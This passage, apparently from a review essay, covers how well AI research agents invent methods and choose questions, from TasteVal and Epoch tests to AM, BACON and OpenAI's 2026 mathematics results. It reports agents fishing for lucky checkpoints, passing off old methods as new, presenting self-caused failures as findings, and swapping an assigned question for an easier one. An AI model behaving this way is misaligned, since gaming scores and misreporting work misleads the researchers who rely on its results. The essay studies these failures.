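$$\frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

and then the geometric mean of these shares. A method that fails to improve even one benchmark gets zero. People designed the score this way to rule out methods that merely fit one test, and the choice mattered. When the agents optimized a single benchmark, their gains didn't carry over to other tests. With the full set, the top method for each of the ten faults also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

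For seven of the faults, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

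A further experiment by Chen and colleagues avoids much of that difficulty. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups performed about equally well, so human guidance on how to solve the problem added nothing measurable. However, the human choice of benchmarks determined whether the solutions were useful outside the test.

The agents still relied heavily on earlier human work, because both groups read the same literature. In a single comparison on sycophancy, removing the literature review cut the improvement from 29.4% to 20.7% of what was possible. The agents tended to settle on the most common approach in the papers. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

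Chen and colleagues had a language model rate how novel the methods for these two faults were. They also ran agents that could pursue only ideas a language model judged novel enough.

| Source of the method | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 36 | 41 |
| Agents, winning method | 39 | 42 |
| Agents with the novelty filter, winning method | 64 | 66 |

The agents' ordinary winners were rated about as novel as the human ideas. But each method was rated on its own, so the ratings don't reflect how similar the agents' methods were to each other. Nearly all of the agents' ideas were variations on the same approach.

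The filter raised the ratings by about 25 points, and the filtered methods did as well or better on the main score. In a separate audit of a model's behavior in longer conversations, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Since the filter picks ideas that a language model rates highly, some of the increase may come from errors in its ratings. The increase still suggests that the agents' usual conservatism is partly a default that instructions can change.

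### When the task demands a new method

In the studies so far, an agent could succeed without doing anything new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which the research group Epoch AI explicitly asked agents to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model. The benchmark for comparison was SDPO, a published technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

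On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gains, but it also slowed training, and the figure falls to 15% after adjusting for time. Even those gains seem to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better result, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their write-ups, they presented the methods as new and barely mentioned the existing work behind them.

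A lack of ideas only partly explains the agents' poor results. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still fell short of its results, as did Fable 5 when given the full text. An agent that can't reproduce a method it has read about would struggle to develop its own, even if it had good ideas.

The comparison with SDPO is also harsher than it looks, since Epoch AI could choose the technique only because it had already worked. Many human projects fail, and few of those become papers. A second human team with 3,000 GPU-hours and no knowledge of SDPO might well have fallen short too. These agents could not match one successful invention, but the test doesn't measure how they compare with typical researchers.

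In October 2026, Epoch AI ran a less controlled but more realistic test, giving six models 11 tasks from its own office work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended tasks that required judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models.

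A round of tests in November included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability.

### What low novelty shows

Most of the expert submissions in TasteVal were combinations of published parts, and the human ideas on sycophancy and power seeking were rated no higher than the agents' winners. These results don't support a sharp contrast between agents that recombine and people who invent. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* that most papers, even highly novel ones, are not new in every contribution they make.

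Judgments of novelty are also unreliable. Human experts often disagree about what counts as new. Liu and colleagues tested automatic checks of the kind that AI research systems use to filter ideas. To see whether the checks catch copies, they disguised 95 published papers as 380 new proposals. To see whether the checks reject good ideas, they collected 400 proposals that contained something researchers later published. The existing checks that caught the most copies also tended to reject the most good ideas. A language model judging whole proposals wrongly rejected 11.8% of the good ones. This fell to 1.5% when the model first received a list of each proposal's separate claims, with the closest earlier work for each claim.

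Errors of that size can't explain the result in TasteVal. Suppose that 5% of the 540 submissions, or 27, were real inventions. The judge would be unlikely to find none of them unless it missed about nine out of ten. A systematic bias could cause that, since a model with web access and plenty of time can find some precedent for almost anything. Having the judge label famous inventions using only earlier papers would test for this bias. If it labeled those Composed or Modified too, the count of zero inventions in TasteVal would reflect the scale more than the models.

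The tasks also discourage novelty. TasteVal allows 40 GPU-hours on one GPU and returns a score within minutes, and Chen and colleagues allow half an hour of training per method. With so little time, a sensible human researcher would also start from the strongest known recipe. A radical idea usually needs several rounds of repair before it beats a well-tuned standard method, and a search that follows the score will drop it before then. But incentives can't fully explain the lack of novelty, because agents in InnovationEval had a far larger budget and were asked for something new, and they still mostly returned old methods under new descriptions.

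Some evidence suggests that language models can have new ideas when they aren't being pushed to improve a score. To build their set of good proposals, Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 3,000 ideas based on the abstracts of 30 recent papers. Another model compared each idea with the closest earlier work and with papers published after Sonnet's training ended. For 407 ideas, or about 14%, it found none of the idea's contributions in the earlier work and at least one in the later papers. It checked only eight earlier and eight later papers, so it may have missed precedents. Some of the ideas were probably obvious next steps, though researchers considered those steps worth publishing. The test also didn't require anyone to make the ideas work, and the agents in InnovationEval failed at that step even when they were given the answer.

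## What research agents do when they choose the question

People can hand over some of the choices in a research project and keep others. From widest to narrowest, these are the field, the question, the evidence that would answer it, the method and the settings. The classical tuning programs described earlier chose only settings. In TasteVal, the agents also chose the method, but people had fixed the problem and the score. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) also leaves only the method open, because its agents start from a stated problem and a stated weakness of the existing solutions. The agents in this section had more freedom, though only one trial run left the field entirely open.

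### A fixed question, with the evidence left open

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took one question from each of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, \$3,000 of model use and a supply of GPUs to write a paper. It could not see the original paper or find its results online. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

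One question was whether a language model's "persona" can be broken down into separate traits that people can measure and control by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a certain kind of network for making predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new, unlabeled data. The agents could choose their hypotheses, methods and evidence within some limits. For example, the detector had to use something that other kinds of model lack.

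The agents did the engineering with little help. They searched the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled those the researchers had started with. The reviewers were interested in one minor result, that training a model on only the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more broadly, but they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

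The reviewers mainly criticized the evidence. The persona agent studied a few traits that it seemed to have picked by hand, and it settled on an approach after five of its planned 42 hours of exploration. The other agent tried six ideas for a detector on artificially altered data and dropped them all within 14 hours. It then argued that no such detector could exist, which a reviewer called "a huge leap", and so in effect replaced its assigned question with an easier one.

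Both agents regularly asked a copy of the model to review their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims in response, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

Two rejections alone are weak evidence. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of at least a "weak accept". If that was right for each paper, both would have failed about half the time ($0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$). Nobody gave a human researcher the same question and six days for comparison. How the agents failed is better evidence, because a third run, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, repeated most of the same mistakes. It did find realistic data, but it spent its \$3,000 in just over two days, mostly before it had a promising solution to test.

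The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.0 and 5.5, so the results may understate what agents can now do.

### Questions drawn from one paper

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) let agents choose the question as well. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, read seven papers on language processing from August and September 2026. Each model, working alone or as a team of copies, proposed five small experiments per paper, with instructions to use the paper as inspiration for novel research. Separate agents then ran nearly all of the 415 experiments, and a panel of language models judged them.

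The judges rated 194 experiments as sound, valuable and new. Because the papers were so recent, "new" mostly meant that nobody had published the idea yet. About 66% built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction. About 44% matched a list of obvious next steps that models had written after reading only the paper. For one paper, the four larger models all began with the same experiment, whether they worked alone or in teams.

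Even the strongest models differed widely in how closely they stuck to the paper. The judges found that about 60% of the experiments from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol went beyond it in a non-obvious way, compared with about 13% of those from Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents were less impressive at choosing among their own ideas. Their top choice matched the judges' favorite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that this choice was better than the experiment they had written down first.

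The agents also set their own thresholds for success in advance. On one paper, four proposals tested the same claim, and the judges read all four results as supporting it. Three proposals had set the threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. A count of successes would therefore have depended partly on how strict a threshold each agent set.

Each experiment had to run within 45 minutes on one GPU, which discourages ambitious questions. The study had no human comparison group, and a researcher asked for five low-compute experiments inspired by a given paper might also propose mostly follow-ups.

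### How widely the ideas range

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) does compare agents with people, and on a far larger scale. Five agent designs and five language models produced 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power. Each idea started from five related papers. The agents could choose both the question and the method and were told to seek novelty, but they did not carry out any of the research.

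To measure breadth, Tang and Yang used a model that turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar vectors. For $n$ ideas with vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$, breadth is the average cosine distance between pairs:

$$B = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i \rVert \, \lVert v_j \rVert}\right)$$

Breadth, $B$, would be 0 if all the ideas were the same. The comparison set was an equal number of human papers drawn from the starting papers in the same area. Breadth averaged 0.554 for the agents' ideas, 7.5% lower than the human papers' 0.599. The agents' ideas were narrower in all 12 scientific fields except mathematics.

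Tang and Yang also measured how far each idea moved from the center of its five starting papers. The average was 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five.

Both comparisons probably exaggerate the difference. An idea that combines five papers tends to lie nearer the middle of an area than a single paper does. A later human paper may cite one of the five only in passing, while the agent had to start from all of them. The human papers also came from ideas that researchers had reconsidered and kept, and many had passed peer review, whereas the study counted every complete idea the agents produced.

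The agents were free to change both the question and the method, but they mostly kept the question and changed the method. Of their ideas, 90.4% introduced a new method, while only 10.5% posed a question that the five starting papers did not contain. A language model did this labeling, and without the same count for human follow-up papers, it is hard to know how low 10.5% is.

The agent's design greatly affected how far its ideas were from the starting papers. A single prompt with no literature search gave a distance of 0.265. Agent Laboratory, in which several agents with different roles discuss the literature, reached 0.382, closing about four fifths of the gap between the single prompt and the human papers. However, its ideas were close to one another and had the lowest breadth of the five designs.

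Stronger models alone may not widen the range of ideas. GPT-5.4, the only leading commercial model in the study, had the narrowest ideas of the five models. But it is well behind the best models of late 2026, and the other four were open models with at most 35 billion parameters.

Distance between vectors does not always measure the kind of variety that matters for a task, as *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) points out. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) instead used categories of research opportunity and method, and also found the models' ideas narrower and heavily concentrated on synthesizing existing work. But training can broaden a model's ideas. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), it raised a small model's coverage of seven types of research from 0.738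 to 0.943, where 1 is an even spread. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a simpler attempt, which prompts an agent to adopt a leading researcher's taste and keep it after a failed experiment.

### Comparison with what people did next

A narrow range of ideas would matter less if the ideas were good. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the agents' proposals with papers people published in 2026. On average, the proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another.

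The agents found the same problems and motivations far more often than the same concrete approaches. This fits Tang and Yang's finding that agents readily propose new methods, but seldom the ones that researchers go on to use.

When agents picked their own topics, they tended to repeat one another. In research on models that simulate an environment, idea diversity for Llama 4 Scout was 35% when agents chose their topics and 61% when a program assigned each agent a topic. The figure for human papers was 84%.

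An idea that nobody pursued in 2026 could still be a missed opportunity. To test this, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review agents' proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The experts rated the proposals lower than the papers, especially on expected success, and rated proposals with no human counterpart lowest. However, people writing in 2026 could respond to that year's results, which the agents could not see. Some agents also used small or inexpensive models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the gap may be smaller for the strongest models.

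### Five papers from one area

The agents in Fujimura (2026), *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, chose their question and then carried out the research. People named only a broad area: societal problems that can be studied with open data. The agent, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, followed a written procedure:

1. Write down the first three ideas and mark them as obvious.
2. List at least six technologies that became possible around 2024 or later, look for judgments outside computer science that each one newly allows, and write at least twelve questions.
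3. Revise or discard questions that fail any of six checks, for example because the answer follows from a definition or because no public data could confirm it.
4. Search for earlier work on the best five, score every question, and get one critique from another model.
5. Choose the question with the highest total for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability.

The agent then had up to 12 hours to write a paper, using a laptop for its computations. A third model reran the analysis and reviewed the draft, and the agent revised it. Fujimura reports all five evaluation runs, in which people gave no research advice:

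| Question | Answer in the final paper |
|---|---|
| Can corrections to yearly satellite data improve screening for changes in tree cover? | Not consistently |
| How much do published forecasts for single places reveal about the chance of several places being hot at once? | They leave wide bounds, which extra statistics narrow |
| Which fields should be sampled to track changes in Swiss crop diversity? | Returning to the same ones reduced the error, but assuming no change did better |
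| How should training points be chosen for mapping small wetlands? | One method found more wetlands, but the gain did not transfer reliably |
| Do satellite data help match wetlands with similar water conditions? | Not established |

All 77 candidate questions concerned society or the environment. Four of the five papers used the same kind of data, numerical summaries of satellite images, even though the runs had no access to one another. The procedure encouraged this, because few recent technologies have both public outputs and public data for checking them.

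Two other models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, reviewed each finished paper twice. Gemini judged all five papers good enough for a workshop, a smaller and less selective meeting than a main conference. Muse Wonder agreed in three of its ten reviews and rated the paper borderline in the other seven. Neither model clearly recommended any of the papers for the main program of a top conference.

| Average rating | Gemini 4 Argon | Muse Wonder |
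|---|---|---|
| Overall (out of 10) | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| Correctness (out of 5) | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Novelty (out of 5) | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Generality (out of 5) | 2.6 | 2.0 |

In 19 of the 20 reviews, the model also judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design. The agent had selected its questions for novelty, generality and unpredictability, but its own scores were a poor guide to how other models would rate the results. Nobody has checked these ratings against human judgment.

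### How a sentence changed the subject

Before the evaluation, Fujimura made 13 development runs with different instructions. Four of them show how strongly the named area influenced the questions:

| Area in the instructions | Candidate questions | Chosen study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 2 in mathematics | A version of the birthday problem |
| Computer science, for AI research agents to read | 18 of 19 on AI, AI tools or research practice | Whether agents check less when results support their hypothesis |
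| Computer science, for people in the field to read | 9 of 15 on computer systems | Savings from storing intermediate results |
| Societal problems, with open data | 14 of 15 on society | Monitoring industrial chemicals in drinking water |

The agent could choose its field only in the run with no assigned area. In that run it considered two ideas, settled on a textbook probability puzzle and used about 12 minutes of its three hours. But it had no procedure for choosing a question, so this one run is weak evidence of what a better-prepared agent would do with the same freedom.

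In the run on stored results, 7 of the 15 candidates concerned storage, compression or similar topics. The instructions had limited the agent's storage, and it seems to have drawn its ideas from its working conditions. The next run used the same model and environment, but a sentence in its instructions named societal problems instead, and none of its candidates matched those from the previous two runs. Other parts of the instructions also changed, so the effect of that sentence is uncertain, but such a complete shift is unlikely to be due to chance.

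The main instructions for the evaluation runs were about 7,300 words long, and another 2,400 words explained how to form a question. They included the six checks and the rule for picking the winner. People had in effect written a scorer for research questions, and the agent searched for questions that scored well. Fujimura's conclusion that leaving the question to the AI makes the human choice of area "small, explicit and testable" therefore understates how much people contributed.

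### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company divides these choices between people and agents. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, set a target of an "intern-level" research assistant by September 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. OpenAI now says it has met the target. It uses "intern" to mean a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

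By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor in its research organization. The company sorted their output into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Output had grown in every category since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of it.

That share is weak evidence about who does the planning, because OpenAI measured it in tokens. A decision to start a project may take one paragraph while the code for it takes thousands of lines, so planning could be a tiny share of the tokens even if agents made every decision.

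The direct statement that people set the priorities is better evidence. Kanke also cites the evaluator METR, which assessed how agents were used inside four leading AI companies and saw no sign that agents were choosing the research agenda or making budget decisions at any of them. These accounts describe what companies have delegated, which may be less than what the agents could do. People also still have to step in on well-defined tasks. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that take a person four to eight hours.

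OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions.

### What a fair test would need

None of these studies gave people and agents the same freedom to choose a question under the same conditions. A fair test would start both from the same papers or the same research area, with equal time, computing power and instructions. Both sides would submit all their proposals, or both would submit only their best. Comparing an agent's unfiltered ideas with published papers favors people, because the papers have already been selected and revised.

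The same team should then carry out both sets of proposals without knowing who wrote them, because an idea can seem better before it is tried. According to Kanke, experts in an early study rated language models' ideas as more novel than human ones, but the advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out. In Kanke's own experiment, even the proposals that the agents had ranked last were run, which shows that this step is feasible for small studies.

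Several human specialists should judge each study's results, again without knowing their origin. Kirgis and colleagues note that when two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. AI judges are cheaper but have their own problems. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, for example, the judge was the same model their system was built on.

The test would also have to be large, because proposals that open a new direction are rare. Suppose 5% of agents' proposals open one, as in Kanke's results, and the true rate for people is 10%. The test would need about 435 proposals from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if many proposals resembled one another, as the agents' proposals do.

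Even then, the first results may not show how good a question was. In The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026), the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid says mathematicians tend to judge a contribution by the new questions it raises, and that settling a conjecture can disappoint them if it leaves nothing further to ask. Researchers could seal a set of human and AI proposals now and return to them in five or ten years. Zhong and colleagues use a similar method, but it covers only eight months and rewards agreement with what people did anyway. A longer test would have to fund work on some of the questions that only agents proposed, because otherwise those questions might have no later results to examine.

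The models would be long out of date by the time those results came in. Sealing a new set of proposals from each generation of models would at least show whether the models' questions were getting better.

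## Whether human problem formulation is a lasting limit

Agents that choose their own questions have so far stayed close to the papers or the subject area that people gave them. This could be a passing weakness of the models of 2026, or it could be a limit that better models will share. The argument for a lasting limit has three premises:

1. A search cannot go beyond the space and the score it works with.
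2. People supply both.
3. Supplying them is a different skill from searching, and there is no score from which a program could learn it.

If all three are true and stay true, automated researchers will keep working on problems framed by people, however good they become at solving them.

### What a search can reach

The premise about space and score is true by definition. If $S$ is the space and $s$ the score, with higher scores better, then any candidate $\hat{x}$ that a search returns satisfies

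$$s(\hat{x}) \le \max_{x \in S} s(x)$$

When the search space is small, human problem formulation limits what a search can find. For example, no search could have found the better bound for the uncertainty inequality until people allowed more than four coefficients.

A research agent that writes code, however, searches the space of all programs that fit its time and memory limits. That space excludes almost nothing a human researcher could have written, so the formula still holds but has little practical effect. In practice, the limit is what the model tends to propose. In $N$ independent attempts, a model will probably produce only programs that have a probability of about $1/N$ or more on each attempt. The model's tendencies come largely from human writing, so it can reproduce human framings even when nobody has built them into the search space.

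The score affects how far a search can get from those habits. Suppose a solution differs from the usual approach in four ways, and the model proposes each of the four changes once in 1,000 attempts. If the changes are independent, making all of them in one attempt takes on average

$$1{,}000^4 = 10^{12} \text{ attempts}$$

If the score rises after each change, the search can keep the improved program and build on it. Even if the changes have to come in a fixed order, it then needs only

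$$4 \times 1{,}000 = 4{,}000 \text{ attempts}$$

This works only when each change is an improvement by itself. It doesn't help with an idea that is useless until it is complete, so the model's habits restrict a search most where partial progress brings no improvement.

Training can also weaken these habits. Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, attributes AI's rapid progress in mathematics partly to computers' ability to check proofs. Developers can use a proof checker to reward any correct proof during training, even one unlike anything a person has written, but most fields have no comparable checker.

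### What people still supply

In the early cell-based searches, people supplied both the search space and the score, but this is less true now. Language models have written search spaces that compete with those of experts, built their own tests when people withheld the score, and chosen questions within a broad area. In these cases, people still supplied the data, the budget and some description of the goal.

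The argument needs to show that what people supply keeps the results within certain limits. A defender could support the premise that people supplied the framing by noting that people wrote the model's training text and started the run, but in that sense the premise would be true of any machine, whatever it did. Teachers and predecessors also supplied the framing for every human scientist in that sense.

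Sometimes even a very short human instruction determines what an agent studies. When Fujimura's instructions named societal problems instead of computer science, nearly all of the agent's candidate questions were about societal problems. A list of what people no longer specify is therefore a poor measure of their remaining influence.

### Learning to formulate problems

The best support for the third premise is Tao's point that mathematicians broadly agree on what a complete and correct proof is but may disagree about which mathematics is interesting or fruitful. A model can practice proving theorems and get a reliable mark each time, but there is no comparable mark for its choice of which theorem to prove.

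A question can still be judged by what later comes of it. Lenat, in *The Nature of Heuristics*, called the rules of thumb that guide research "compiled hindsight", which suggests that people also learn from results which questions to ask. But if it takes ten years to find out whether a question was fruitful, a researcher will see only a few outcomes before retiring. A model can at least draw on the published record of everyone else's questions, though that record leaves out most of the questions that led nowhere.

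Any measure of fruitfulness a developer picks may also fail once a model is trained to maximize it. Tao argues that problem solving, a fairly accurate proxy for the deeper aims of mathematics while proofs were scarce, has already become misleading now that proofs are abundant. A count of follow-up papers could become misleading in the same way, since the questions that produce the most papers may just be the easiest to extend.

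It is also doubtful that formulating problems is a separate skill from solving them. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Cohn (2026) argues that nobody can figure out what they need to know without the crucial understanding. If that understanding comes from working on problems, a system that solves enough of them might learn to pose good ones. It might also solve them without gaining the understanding Cohn means, and would then still be unable to pose good ones.

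Human researchers also inherit their framings. *The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad, 2026) opens with the philosopher Howard Stein's remark that mathematics went through a "second birth" in the nineteenth century. Changes on that scale took generations, and most mathematicians at the time worked on questions they had inherited. Very few people reframe a field in a lifetime, so a fairer test than giving an agent six days would be to let a large community of agents build on its own results for years. No one has run that experiment.

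### AM and Eurisko

Researchers had a version of this debate in the 1970s and 1980s about AM, a program that chose its own mathematical topics. Douglas Lenat built it to define new concepts and study them. According to Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, AM started with very incomplete descriptions of about a hundred ideas from elementary set theory, such as union, and 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. It kept a queue of small tasks, each with reasons why it might be worthwhile. One task might be to look for generalizations of prime numbers, because primes had turned out to be so useful. Other heuristics rated the results for usefulness and interest.

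In one hour AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts, including natural numbers and arithmetic. It also arrived at unique factorization, the theorem that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way. After that, it stopped making discoveries. Haase recalls in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM had made super-intelligent machines seem within reach, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed.

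Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used Lenat's program AM as a case study of impressive-looking AI research whose methods remain obscure. Lenat had described a simple loop that always took the best task from the queue. But some of the published rules relied on terms he never defined, and one raised the priority of anything the user had recently mentioned. Such a rule lets human judgment influence the search without leaving much trace. Readers therefore couldn't tell how much the described method had contributed to AM's discoveries, though Ritchie and Hanna did not establish that Lenat had steered the program to them. Lenat conceded some sloppiness in the original account and agreed that reporting should be better, but disputed many of the detailed criticisms.

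Lenat first attributed AM's success to its heuristics, and thought it stalled because it could not invent powerful new ones for the new fields it reached. Lenat and Brown later put more weight on the representation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. AM stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a programming language with close ties to the foundations of mathematics, so a small change to a program often produced another meaningful mathematical idea.

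A test of whether two lists are identical shows how this works. Leaving out the rule for when a list ends, it is

$$\text{same}(x, y) = \text{same}(\text{first } x, \text{first } y) \;\text{and}\; \text{same}(\text{rest } x, \text{rest } y)$$

The program compares the first items of two lists, then does the same with whatever remains. If a random change deletes the condition that compares items, the program steps along both lists and checks only that they end together, so it tests whether they have equal length. That test is close to the idea of number. Good candidates are common in a space like this because of the language that people chose.

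Lenat's next program, Eurisko, treated heuristics as another subject to explore. Random changes to a heuristic written as one large block of Lisp code rarely made sense, so Lenat created a language that split each heuristic into dozens of labeled slots for its conditions, actions and other properties. Small changes were usually meaningful again, but only because people had fitted the language to the subject. One heuristic that Eurisko produced earned a very high rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable idea appeared, the same kind of loophole that modern agents find in their scorers.

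Eurisko's best-known success was a fleet of ships that won a national war-game tournament in 1981. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. If neither could have, the Shapley value would give each of them exactly half the credit, so the 60% must measure something else, such as effort.

The two reasons Lenat gave for AM's failure apply less to language models. AM had no heuristics for the fields it discovered, whereas a language model has learned from the written advice of nearly every field. Lenat also needed a special language in which small changes would make sense, while a language model can make sensible changes to ordinary code because it has learned what code does. Both advantages come from human writing, so a model could still stall, as AM did, in a field so new that nobody has written down how to work in it.

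### Kepler's law from a prepared table

BACON, a program from the late 1970s and 1980s, looked for laws in tables of numbers. If two quantities rise together, it tries their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it tries their product. It stops when a result is constant. Given each planet's average distance from the Sun, $D$, and the time it takes to go around once, $P$, BACON could rediscover Kepler's third law in three steps:

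| Planet | $D$ (Earth = 1) | $P$ (years) | $D/P$ | $D^2/P$ | $D^3/P^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

$D$ and $P$ rise together, so the program computes their ratio, $D/P$. This ratio falls as $D$ rises, so the program multiplies it by $D$ to get $D^2/P$. Because $D^2/P$ rises as $D/P$ falls, the program multiplies these two terms and gets $D^3/P^2$, which is constant.

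In *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) used BACON as one of their main examples of AI that starts from hand-coded representations. Such a program skips the process by which people turn a mass of complex data into a few relevant concepts. Kepler started from records of where the planets appeared in the sky, and had to work out the shapes of their orbits and which quantities were worth comparing, whereas BACON was given a table with only the two relevant columns.

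More search would remove part of this help. With 50 columns, a program could try all 1,225 pairs, but it couldn't try a quantity that nobody had thought to put in the table. A defender of BACON might reply that another program could prepare the table. Chalmers and colleagues reject this in advance, because they hold that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thinking even in principle. Many researchers who studied analogy disagreed and continued to divide it into separate steps, such as finding a similar case and matching its parts.

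The original objection only partly applies to language models, which can start from raw data, text or images and change how they describe a problem halfway through. But most benchmarks for research agents still provide a prepared dataset and a named measure of success, so good results on them don't show that an agent could have picked the relevant quantities itself.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics offers the largest test of what a model can do when humans choose the questions but constrain little else. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers that an unreleased model had produced on 372 open problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The average result took about as much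 computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

The model solved or advanced 372 of the 4,000 problems it tried (about 9%) and fully solved about 6%. Unlike in architecture search, no one had listed the allowed proof steps or built a search space for each problem. OpenAI has published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't check how much guidance the other prompts contained. It also disclosed that one of the most important results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure.

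People had not expected some of the methods to work. One famous problem is whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. For solutions in whole numbers, mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists. The version for fractions stayed open because nobody could define the whole numbers inside the fractions with the right kind of formula. The model's proof doesn't need such a definition. Other results used less original methods. In the paper on the zeta function, the model's stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. By TasteVal's standard for machine learning, that would be closer to Composed or Modified than to Invented, but it solved a problem that people had not solved.

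The answers could be unexpected too. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written $\omega$, describes how the number of arithmetic operations grows when two $n$-by-$n$ matrices are multiplied by the best possible method:

$$\text{operations} \approx n^{\omega}$$

The schoolbook method of matrix multiplication has an exponent of 3. Volker Strassen lowered it to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had lowered it to about 2.371. The exponent cannot be less than 2, because the product has $n^2$ entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. OpenAI claims to have proved that it is exactly 9/4 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

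The proof has two halves. The first, from early October, is a method that reaches an exponent of 9/4. Several human researchers have since reproved or extended this half, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains it for specialists. The second half, from November, rules out anything faster. It shows that a faster algorithm could be used repeatedly to shrink a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. But a separate result shows that such networks can't shrink below a certain size, so the faster algorithm can't exist. OpenAI has formalized the exponent in Lean for algorithms that use no division.

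The wording of the question mattered here. AlphaEvolve had searched for matrix methods with fewer multiplications, and a search scored that way can return only faster methods, not a proof that the exponent cannot go below 9/4. Asking what the exponent is allowed both kinds of result. Because a proof checker does not depend on what experts expect, the surprising answer was not at a disadvantage, as it might have been if the score had been the approval of experts who believed the exponent was 2.

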